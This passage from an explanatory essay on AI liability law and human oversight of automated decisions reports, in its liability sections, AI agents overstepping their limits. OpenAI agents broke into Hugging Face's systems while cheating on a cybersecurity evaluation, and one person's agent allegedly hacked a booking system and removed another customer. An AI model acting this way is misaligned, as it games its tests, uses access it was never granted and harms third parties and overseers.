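More often, a victim has to show negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. The owner was negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

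B < P × L

If a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, the right-hand side is the expected harm that the precaution prevents. In the loan example, the data on irregular incomes costs €30,000 a month and prevents €50,000 of harm, so leaving it out is negligent. The second safeguard costs €40,000 and would prevent €25,000 of harm, so the companies can leave it out without being negligent.

Once the companies have installed the income data, they have taken reasonable care, so under negligence the applicants bear the remaining €50,000 a month, whereas under strict liability the companies do. The table shows what the vendor and the bank together would pay each month for safeguards and compensation under each rule, if every victim claimed and negligent companies paid only for the harm that the income data would have prevented.

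| Safeguards | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | €0 | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Income data | €30,000 | €30,000 | €80,000 |
| Both | €70,000 | €70,000 | €95,000 |

The companies' cheapest choice is to do nothing if they face no liability, and to buy only the income data under either liability rule. In this example, strict liability therefore changes who bears the remaining €50,000 but doesn't make the companies more careful than the other rule does.

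### What strict liability adds

In practice the rules can also lead to different behaviour, because a court applying the Hand formula has to know what precautions were available. Suppose the vendor's engineers discover a change that would cost €5,000 a month and spare another 20 applicants a combined monthly loss of €10,000. A refused applicant is unlikely to hear of the change, so probably nobody will accuse the vendor of negligence for leaving it out. Under strict liability the vendor would save €5,000 a month by making it. The argument that liability works even if nobody outside the company knows what care requires is therefore much stronger for strict liability than for negligence.

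Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few legal precedents define the standard of care for AI, meaning how careful companies have to be when they develop AI tools. A company that doesn't know how much care a court will require may spend too little or too much on safety.

Strict liability and negligence also differ in how much of an activity they lead a company to carry out, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980. Suppose the bank's loan officers assess 2,000 small-business loans a month by hand, and the bank considers automating that work too. Automation would save €15,000 a month in wages, but the system would wrongly refuse 40 more applicants a month than the loan officers do, which would cost those applicants €20,000. In negligence cases, courts usually ask how carefully a company did something and rarely whether it should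 have done less of it. A bank that takes reasonable care can therefore automate the loans, keep the €15,000 and leave applicants with the €20,000 loss. Under strict liability, the bank would have to pay for that loss, so it would keep the loan officers.

American courts apply strict liability to some activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with explosives. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. If he is right, a negligence rule would leave victims uncompensated for the harms that care cannot prevent. The argument does not easily apply to credit scoring, which is common and causes moderate harm.

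### Companies that escape the bill

These calculations assume that companies pay for the harm they cause. Most wrongly refused applicants never learn that the bank made a mistake, and few would go to court over €500. Suppose one in ten of them wins compensation under strict liability. Without the income data, the companies would pay €10,000 a month in compensation. With it, they would pay €5,000 in compensation and €30,000 for the data. They would save money by leaving the data out, even though it prevents €50,000 of harm a month.

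A company may also be too poor to pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and Shavell analysed the problem in 1986. In the earlier example, a data theft has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each month and would cost customers €100 million, so the expected harm is €100,000 a month. If the vendor alone is liable and has assets of €20 million, it can lose at most €20,000 a month on average (0.001 × €20 million). Under the Hand formula, the vendor should buy better security if it costs €40,000 a month and halves the risk, because it prevents €50,000 of expected harm. But the vendor would save money by going without it and risking bankruptcy.

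A government could require companies to carry insurance. Victims could claim against the insurer, which would have its own reason to inspect each company's security and charge more if it was poor. This works less well for the most capable AI models, because insurers have no loss history on which to base premiums. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, warns that a single failure could cause more harm than any insurer can absorb. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that the leading AI companies form a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Each company would then have money at stake in the others' safety, though a mutual could still run out of money in a catastrophe.

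The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a company could never pay for a catastrophe, he would make it pay in advance, through punitive damages (payments on top of compensation) in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

Suppose the vendor's weak security also creates a one in a hundred chance each month of a smaller breach that costs customers €1 million, which the vendor can pay. The large theft would leave €80 million unpaid, an expected €80,000 a month. Dividing that by the monthly chance of a small breach gives punitive damages of €8 million for each small breach (€80,000 ÷ 0.01). The vendor's expected payments would then equal the whole expected harm of €110,000 a month. Better security that halved both risks would save it €55,000 a month, so it would spend the €40,000.

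Weil is concerned with developers of advanced AI, and an incident in July 2026 resembles the cases he has in mind. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in. It grew out of the agents' efforts to cheat on the tests. Porcaro describes the known loss of data as fairly benign, since the agents took answers to a test. Compensation for that loss would be small, but Weil's punitive damages would reflect the risk that agents that break into other companies' computers unnoticed could do far more damage next time.

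The proposal has serious difficulties. A court would have to base the payment on its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The proposal does not always solve the problem of companies that cannot pay, either. If the large theft cost €10 billion, the punitive damages for each small breach would be about €1 billion, which the vendor could not afford either. The method suits a large developer whose systems cause some moderate accidents before a catastrophic one.

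### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU already has strict liability for defective products and is extending it to AI. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and applies to products first placed on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The older law still covers earlier products, although a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

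**Software as a product.** The directive covers software installed on a device or used over the internet, and its preamble includes AI systems. The vendor of the scoring system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for that software's defects. In the United States, courts have not settled whether AI is a product. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes a ruling in which a court treated Character.AI's language model as a product and let product liability claims go ahead.

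A product is **defective** if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect" or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it, whether it can keep learning after the sale, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. A contract between vendor and customer does not settle whether the product is defective. For example, the software in the X-ray device that crushed a patient did what its specification required, but hospitals can expect a technician to enter the wrong height at some point, and a court might find that the device should have allowed for that mistake.

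The directive is less strict than the rule in the loan calculation because the victim has to show a defect. A tumour detector that is 94 per cent accurate will miss some tumours, and a patient whose tumour it missed has to show that she could have expected better. If a court finds that 94 per cent was safe enough, she gets nothing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill for the United States under which victims of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models would not have to prove a defect, and the developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own.

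Someone who brings a plausible claim can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The company can ask the court to keep trade secrets confidential but cannot refuse disclosure simply by invoking them. The court can also order the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters for AI because a victim would learn little from a million lines of training data.

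**Presumptions.** The victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court presumes a defect in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

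If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions. A duty under the AI Act could therefore help a victim in court, if judges regard it as the relevant kind of safety requirement.

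The new directive provides compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used the property only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the victim used the data for any professional purpose. The 1985 law excluded property damage below €500, but the new directive has no minimum.

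A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It also cannot exclude liability to victims by contract. For the harms it covers, the directive prevents what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.

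Every EU country has to write the Product Liability Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. As of August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's overview, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and the legal blog Inside Privacy. Reed Smith counted another twelve countries with draft laws, including Germany and Italy, and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Victims generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. National laws will also differ. Finland plans to keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will mostly allow that defence.

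### Why the loan applicant may get nothing

The applicant has lost €500 because she had to borrow elsewhere on worse terms, but the score did not injure her or damage anything she owns. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and the directive's preamble states that neither pure economic loss nor discrimination should trigger liability by itself. She might have a claim if the refusal had made her ill, but she would have to show medically recognised harm and trace it to a lack of safety in the software. The directive could compensate her for personal files, such as photos, destroyed by faulty software, but probably not for the wrongful refusal.

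She can still rely on other laws, which the directive leaves in place. If the bank broke data protection law, for instance by making an unlawful automated decision, she can claim compensation. The 150 applicants from an ethnic minority can use EU law on racial discrimination, which covers services offered to the public. Once they show facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove there was none. The other 50 would have to rely mainly on contract law or national negligence rules, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

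The applicants would therefore probably bear most of the €100,000 a month, even though Europe has just updated its liability law for software. Making claims easier to prove does not help people whose losses the law does not recognise. Lawmakers who want the companies to pay would have to widen the kinds of damage that the directive covers or write a separate rule for decisions such as those about credit and jobs.

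### The political dispute

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The proposal might have helped the loan applicant, because it was not limited to injury and damage to property or data. But it left national law to decide which losses to compensate, so it did not guarantee her the €500 either.

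The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the withdrawal to the Commission's effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. On 22 October 2026 the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over the issue in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. The Greens also want a liability act. Their member Kim van Sparrentak said it should cover harm that occurs while companies develop and test AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook.

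The Commission's position is close to Kokalari's. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. But the dispute does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Jahangir interviewed, lists the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

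In the United States, some officials favour liability because they see it as an alternative to regulation. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But in March 2026 the White House had recommended that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). The same policy framework urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability rules, according to The Fulcrum. These positions are hard to combine, because liability can replace regulation only if it covers the harms that regulation would have prevented, and some of those involve misuse.

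In September 2026, some US senators discussed a federal duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). At a hearing on 30 September, the Republican Josh Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal law, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

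Hawley's slogan describes strict liability, but his plan was narrower. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he wanted to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The man made an ordinary request, and the developer may have taken many precautions, so neither was obviously reckless. That customer might therefore get nothing under Hawley's plan, but strict liability would give her a claim.

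At the same hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He also pointed out that many criminal laws require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to an autonomous system.

Stanciuc, citing Politico, writes that after the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The suggestion is notable because OpenAI could have to pay under it. Like Hawley's bill and Ohm's proposal, it concerns dangerous agents and would not help people who lose €500 because of an ordinary scoring error.

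### The case against more liability

Opponents argue mainly that liability discourages useful innovation. A developer that pays for all the harm its model does, but earns only a small part of the benefit, may abandon a model that would make society better off. Suppose a medical model would prevent €10 million of illness a year and cause €2 million of harm, but hospitals will pay only €1 million for it. Under strict liability, the developer would lose money and withdraw the model. Senators such as Joni Ernst add that the United States would fall behind China if it slowed down.

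Van Sparrentak answers that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. That is a fair answer for a defective product, but the medical model may do harm without being defective, so the objection remains. It is strongest where the benefits go largely to people who do not pay for them, as with basic research or free software. It is much weaker for a credit score that a vendor sells to a bank, because the companies can charge for most of the value. If such a product is profitable only because applicants bear the losses, it may not be worth having.

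Kahn warns that strict liability could also curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Developers who give a model away cannot supervise its use or raise its price to cover claims. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to run the service itself, to control the risk and keep the profit. The EU directive's exemption for non-commercial software reduces the danger to open source but leaves some victims with nobody to sue.

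A badly designed rule can harm the people it is meant to protect. If the bank had to pay €500 for each wrongful refusal but nothing when it lent to people who could not repay, it would have a reason to lower its lending standards, and some applicants would get loans that ruined them.

Strict liability does not remove the problem of proving causation. Suppose the bank refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants each month, and a test with random loans shows that 200 of those refused would have repaid. Without further evidence, each refused applicant has a 10 per cent chance of being one of the 200. If a court requires proof that something is more likely than not, all 2,000 will lose. A court could instead award each of them a tenth of the €500. The companies would then pay the correct total of €100,000, but 1,800 people whom the bank rightly refused would each get €50. Some legal systems calculate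 damages this way in certain medical cases, but it is not the general rule. An applicant who borrowed the same amount elsewhere and repaid it would have better evidence, but only after several years.

Critics also argue that new liability rules would duplicate the AI Act. A company could spend heavily on complying with Article 9 and still have to pay for harm, under court decisions that vary between 27 countries. This is a reasonable complaint about cost and uncertainty. But the Act enforces its duties with fines, which do not go to the applicant who was harmed. Its duties for high-risk systems will also not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now there is no duplication in credit scoring.

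### What liability leaves to regulators

Even a generous liability law would not make regulation unnecessary. In 1984 Shavell compared the two and argued that liability has an advantage where companies know more about their risks than regulators do. It also tends to cost less to administer, because courts act only after harm has occurred. Regulation has an advantage where companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, or where they are likely to escape a lawsuit.

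For AI, this favours a mixture of liability and regulation. The vendor knows its model better than any regulator does, so liability could encourage it to find safeguards that outsiders haven't thought of. But refused applicants rarely sue, so a regulator has reason to test scoring systems for wrongful refusals. The most capable models could do more damage than any company can pay for, so somebody has to check their safeguards in advance. Relying on liability alone would be most dangerous where the harm is irreversible, because a lawsuit begins only after the harm has happened.

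Liability can also weaken risk management. If a bank records that the income data would cost €30,000 and prevent €50,000 of harm, but doesn't buy the data, the record is proof of its negligence. Its lawyers may therefore advise it not to do the calculation. The EU directive discourages companies from withholding such records in court, but gives them less reason to create them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts liability with granting companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity might make companies more open, but victims would lose their compensation.

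Compensating someone is also different from answering to them, as Nissenbaum points out. The difference matters most when a case settles, which can happen before the company has disclosed anything. In the loan case, the vendor's insurer could send the applicant €500 without anyone explaining to her why the bank refused her, and the bank could use the same model to assess her next application. Some lawsuits seek something other than payment. In September 2026, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in. Liu reports that the group is not asking for damages but for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

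## The view that a human must stay in charge, and how well human reviewers do

Compensation can leave the applicant with €500 and nobody to talk to. On another view of accountability, the bank's main duty is to give her a person who can look at her case and change the result, who in the loan example is the loan officer.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, in the White House's policy framework and in state legislation. Researchers can test this safeguard by giving people faulty AI advice and measuring how much of it they correct. People have done badly in most of these tests, though there are important exceptions.

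### Why a person should decide

Part of the argument for keeping a human in charge is that blaming a human can do some good. A loan officer who is blamed for refusing someone out of prejudice can feel guilty, apologise and act differently next time. Blaming a scoring model achieves nothing, because it cannot feel guilt or be punished.

An officer can also give reasons and listen to the applicant's response. If he refuses her because her income is irregular, she can reply that her three largest clients have signed contracts for the coming year, and he can change his mind. The model can use that information only if somebody has built an input field for it.

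Finally, a person can show mercy. Any rule that works well on average will treat some people too harshly, and nobody can list all those cases in advance. One teacher in a Greek study of AI grading asked how to grade a child "who, if held back, will be married off at 12". A loan officer might forgive three missed payments by someone who was nursing a dying parent.

None of this helps the applicant if the officer can only read out the score and cannot change the outcome, however understanding he is.

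Some evidence suggests that people with this power use it well. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) studied American call workers who see an algorithm's risk score when they decide which reports about children in danger to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. Their decisions also showed substantially smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced, although the disparities were no smaller than before the agency introduced the algorithm.

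### Forms of human oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Under this definition, a bank can oversee its scoring system in several ways that catch different problems.

The most familiar form of human control is approval of each decision. No decision takes effect until the loan officer has signed it, so in principle he can prevent every wrongful refusal. But one officer working 160 hours a month would have 58 seconds for each of the 10,000 applications. If the bank refuses 2,000 of them and he reviews only those, he has just under five minutes for each.

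Alternatively, the system could decide by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The officer might notice that the refusal rate has jumped from 20 to 35 per cent and switch the system off until somebody finds the cause. Monitoring takes much less time and works well for sudden failures, but it would not reveal the ordinary 200 wrongful refusals, because nothing unusual happens when the system makes them.

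People can also review aggregate results over weeks or months, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, and then retrain or redesign the system. The scoring system wrongly refuses 15 per cent of minority applicants (150 of 1,000) but about 0.6 per cent of everyone else (50 of 9,000). An officer who reads one file at a time may never notice this difference, but an analyst with a month of results could, provided that the bank has lent to a random sample of the applicants the system refused. By then, the applicants wrongly refused that month have already been harmed.

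### Meaningful human control

Putting a person next to a system does not give that person control of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing. They take the term "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons.

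The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The bank has a good reason to refuse people who could not repay. A model that refuses a self-employed applicant for having no monthly salary, when she would have repaid, does not track that reason. It therefore fails the condition even if an officer signs every refusal.

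Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who both understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition is not met if, for example, the vendor's engineers understand a lending model but regard lending decisions as the bank's business, while the loan officer accepts responsibility for the decisions but does not know how the model works.

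Under this account, a signature on every decision is neither necessary nor enough for control. A well-designed system could meet both conditions with nobody watching. However, the account doesn't specify how closely a system has to track the right reasons, so the bank can't use it to decide whether wrongly refusing 2 per cent of applicants amounts to a loss of control.

### What EU law requires

The European Commission summarises Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as a person's right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically.

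A bank may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore allows the bank to involve a human only after the refusal.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might argue that its loan officer's signature takes every refusal outside the article. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

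The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses a similar case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but often followed the tool, which some researchers call "quasi-automation". The EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

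Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the person doing the overseeing. Vendors must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In particular, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence speaks against it;
- interpret the output correctly;
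- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the bank must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties, like the Act's rules on risk management, will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

The Commission's original proposal would have required overseers to "fully" understand the system's capacities and limits. The final wording requires them to properly understand the relevant ones, which is more realistic for a loan officer. But Article 14 sets no minimum number of errors that an overseer must catch. If the bank's officer had training, authority and a stop button but corrected almost no errors, a regulator might find it hard to show that the bank had broken the rule.

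### Biased advice

In an experiment that closely resembles the loan example, the Commission's own researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

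About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

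The warning did not prevent discrimination against the applicants. Professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women, but those who used the discriminatory AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet these professionals often disregarded the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals adopted some of the AI's discriminatory bias while ignoring much of its useful information. In follow-up interviews, participants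 also said that they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, which suggests that loan officers may not protect applicants from the bank.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people followed biased advice much more closely. They recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen résumés. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to catch participants who were not paying attention. Since participants had to pick three people, they normally ended up favouring one group by two to one.

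Without AI advice, participants favoured the white candidates for well-paid jobs 49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 90 per cent when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only non-white candidates. With milder bias, at levels the researchers had measured in real language models, it was 75 per cent. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often followed them.

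The experiment probably exaggerates how much a biased system would influence a professional recruiter. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, nobody's job was at stake, and because the candidates were equally good, participants could let the AI break the tie without choosing a worse one. But these ties also show a weakness of approving decisions one by one. Every candidate chosen was qualified, so no individual choice was wrong. The discrimination appeared only when the researchers added up the choices, as it would in the bank's monthly results.

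### Plain errors

A reviewer might do better when the mistake is obvious. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a list of which of its five answers were right. All of the teachers saw a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, but some had work that deserved an 8 and others had work that deserved a 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and the other half that an AI had.

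When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague gave grades that were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.6 points when the suggestion was labelled as coming from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

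A wrongful refusal is a harsh error, so if the bank's loan officers behave like these teachers, they will be least likely to correct the machine when it is unfair to the applicant. But the teachers also left much of the error in place when they thought a colleague had made it. Most of the problem was a general reluctance to move far from a number already written down, and the AI label made it somewhat worse. Unlike loan officers, the teachers also had an answer key.

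*Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* compares human reviewers with the algorithm they oversaw in three experiments. The 5,798 participants each made 20 decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants. They did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors and sometimes added to them, and their political preferences affected which kind of error they made. Clearer instructions and rewards for accuracy helped, but the reviewers still made more errors than the algorithm would have made alone.

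### Good advice that experts waste

People can also fail by trusting a system too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone and others with the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

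The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. But seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists moved towards the AI's estimates, but not far enough. The estimates improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own opinion, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. A loan officer could make the second mistake too. Suppose an applicant's odds of repaying are 1 to 1, and a missed payment in her file halves them to 1 to 2, a one-in-three chance. The officer sees the missed payment and then a low score that the model gave her because of it. If he counts the missed payment again, he halves the odds a second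 time and puts her chance of repaying at one in five.

The clinical history did improve the diagnoses, which supports the claim that people can use information a system lacks. But Agarwal and colleagues conclude that giving a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone is usually better than giving it to a radiologist with AI advice, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence correctly. This is a problem for a rule that requires a human to review every recommendation.

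### Why breast screening went better

The most encouraging evidence comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a system first scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk.

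Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

The Swedish trial measured whether radiologists and AI together found more cancers, while the Greek and Commission experiments tested how people respond when the advice is wrong or unfair. A good AI could improve cancer detection overall even if radiologists missed most of its mistakes. The EDPS describes a smaller study in which 27 radiologists received AI suggestions for 50 mammograms. Their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were incorrect.

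Besides assessing each case, the Swedish system also directed the second radiologist to the images where a second reading was most useful. A bank could do the same by having its model refer applications on which its confidence is low, so that an officer spends half an hour on each of 300 files instead of a minute on each of 10,000.

Feedback probably helps too. A biopsy can show a radiologist whether a suspicious area was cancer, and a cancer that appears before the next screening can reveal a miss. The loan officer gets no such feedback on the people he refuses. Participants in the Commission's study also complained about the lack of feedback and asked for more guidance on when to overrule the AI.

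*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* argues that reviewers judge less independently when they see the algorithm's advice too early, get a condensed version of the case and have too much to do. Its evidence is a simulation in which language models play the reviewers, so the result is only a reason to run the same test with people. The case of the American call workers suggests that the conditions of review matter in practice, since those workers had information besides the score and the authority to depart from it.

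The Swedish trial tested these conditions together, so it does not show which of them made the difference. It also had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. But the loan officer has few of the Swedish radiologists' advantages, and his results would probably be closer to those of the experiments.

### Blame without control

If the loan officer corrects one wrongful refusal in ten, 180 remain. Applicants still lose €90,000 a month, and when a regulator asks what went wrong, the bank can now point to the officer's signature on each refusal.

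The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for an accident despite having had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea by asking 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose. For some participants, an AI blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

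People allowed only one action made better decisions than the others but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. They also felt they had less influence on the outcome and understood it less well. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The paper is inconsistent about whether people with one option also judged the AI's responsibility differently, but their view of the developer did not change.

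This partly supports Elish's idea. A person who can only press the button the machine has chosen does not feel in charge, and it would be unfair to blame them as if they were. But a moral crumple zone depends on whom other people blame, and Faas and colleagues asked only the overseers. Their experiment cannot show whether a court, an employer or the public would excuse someone who had no real choice.

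In the last emergency, every available action led to a crash, yet participants with several options felt more responsible than those with one. A company could take advantage of this by giving its reviewers choices that don't affect the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not count as oversight under the AI Act.

The loan officer can approve the refusal or overrule it, but with 58 seconds for each file he can rarely find grounds to overrule. The EDPS notes that reviewers may also hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. The officer's manager will hear about it if someone he accepts defaults, but nobody will hear about it if he wrongly refuses someone. He may well feel responsible for the 180 refusals, but the bank decided how much time he had and what would count against him.

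### Should institutions have to prove that oversight works?

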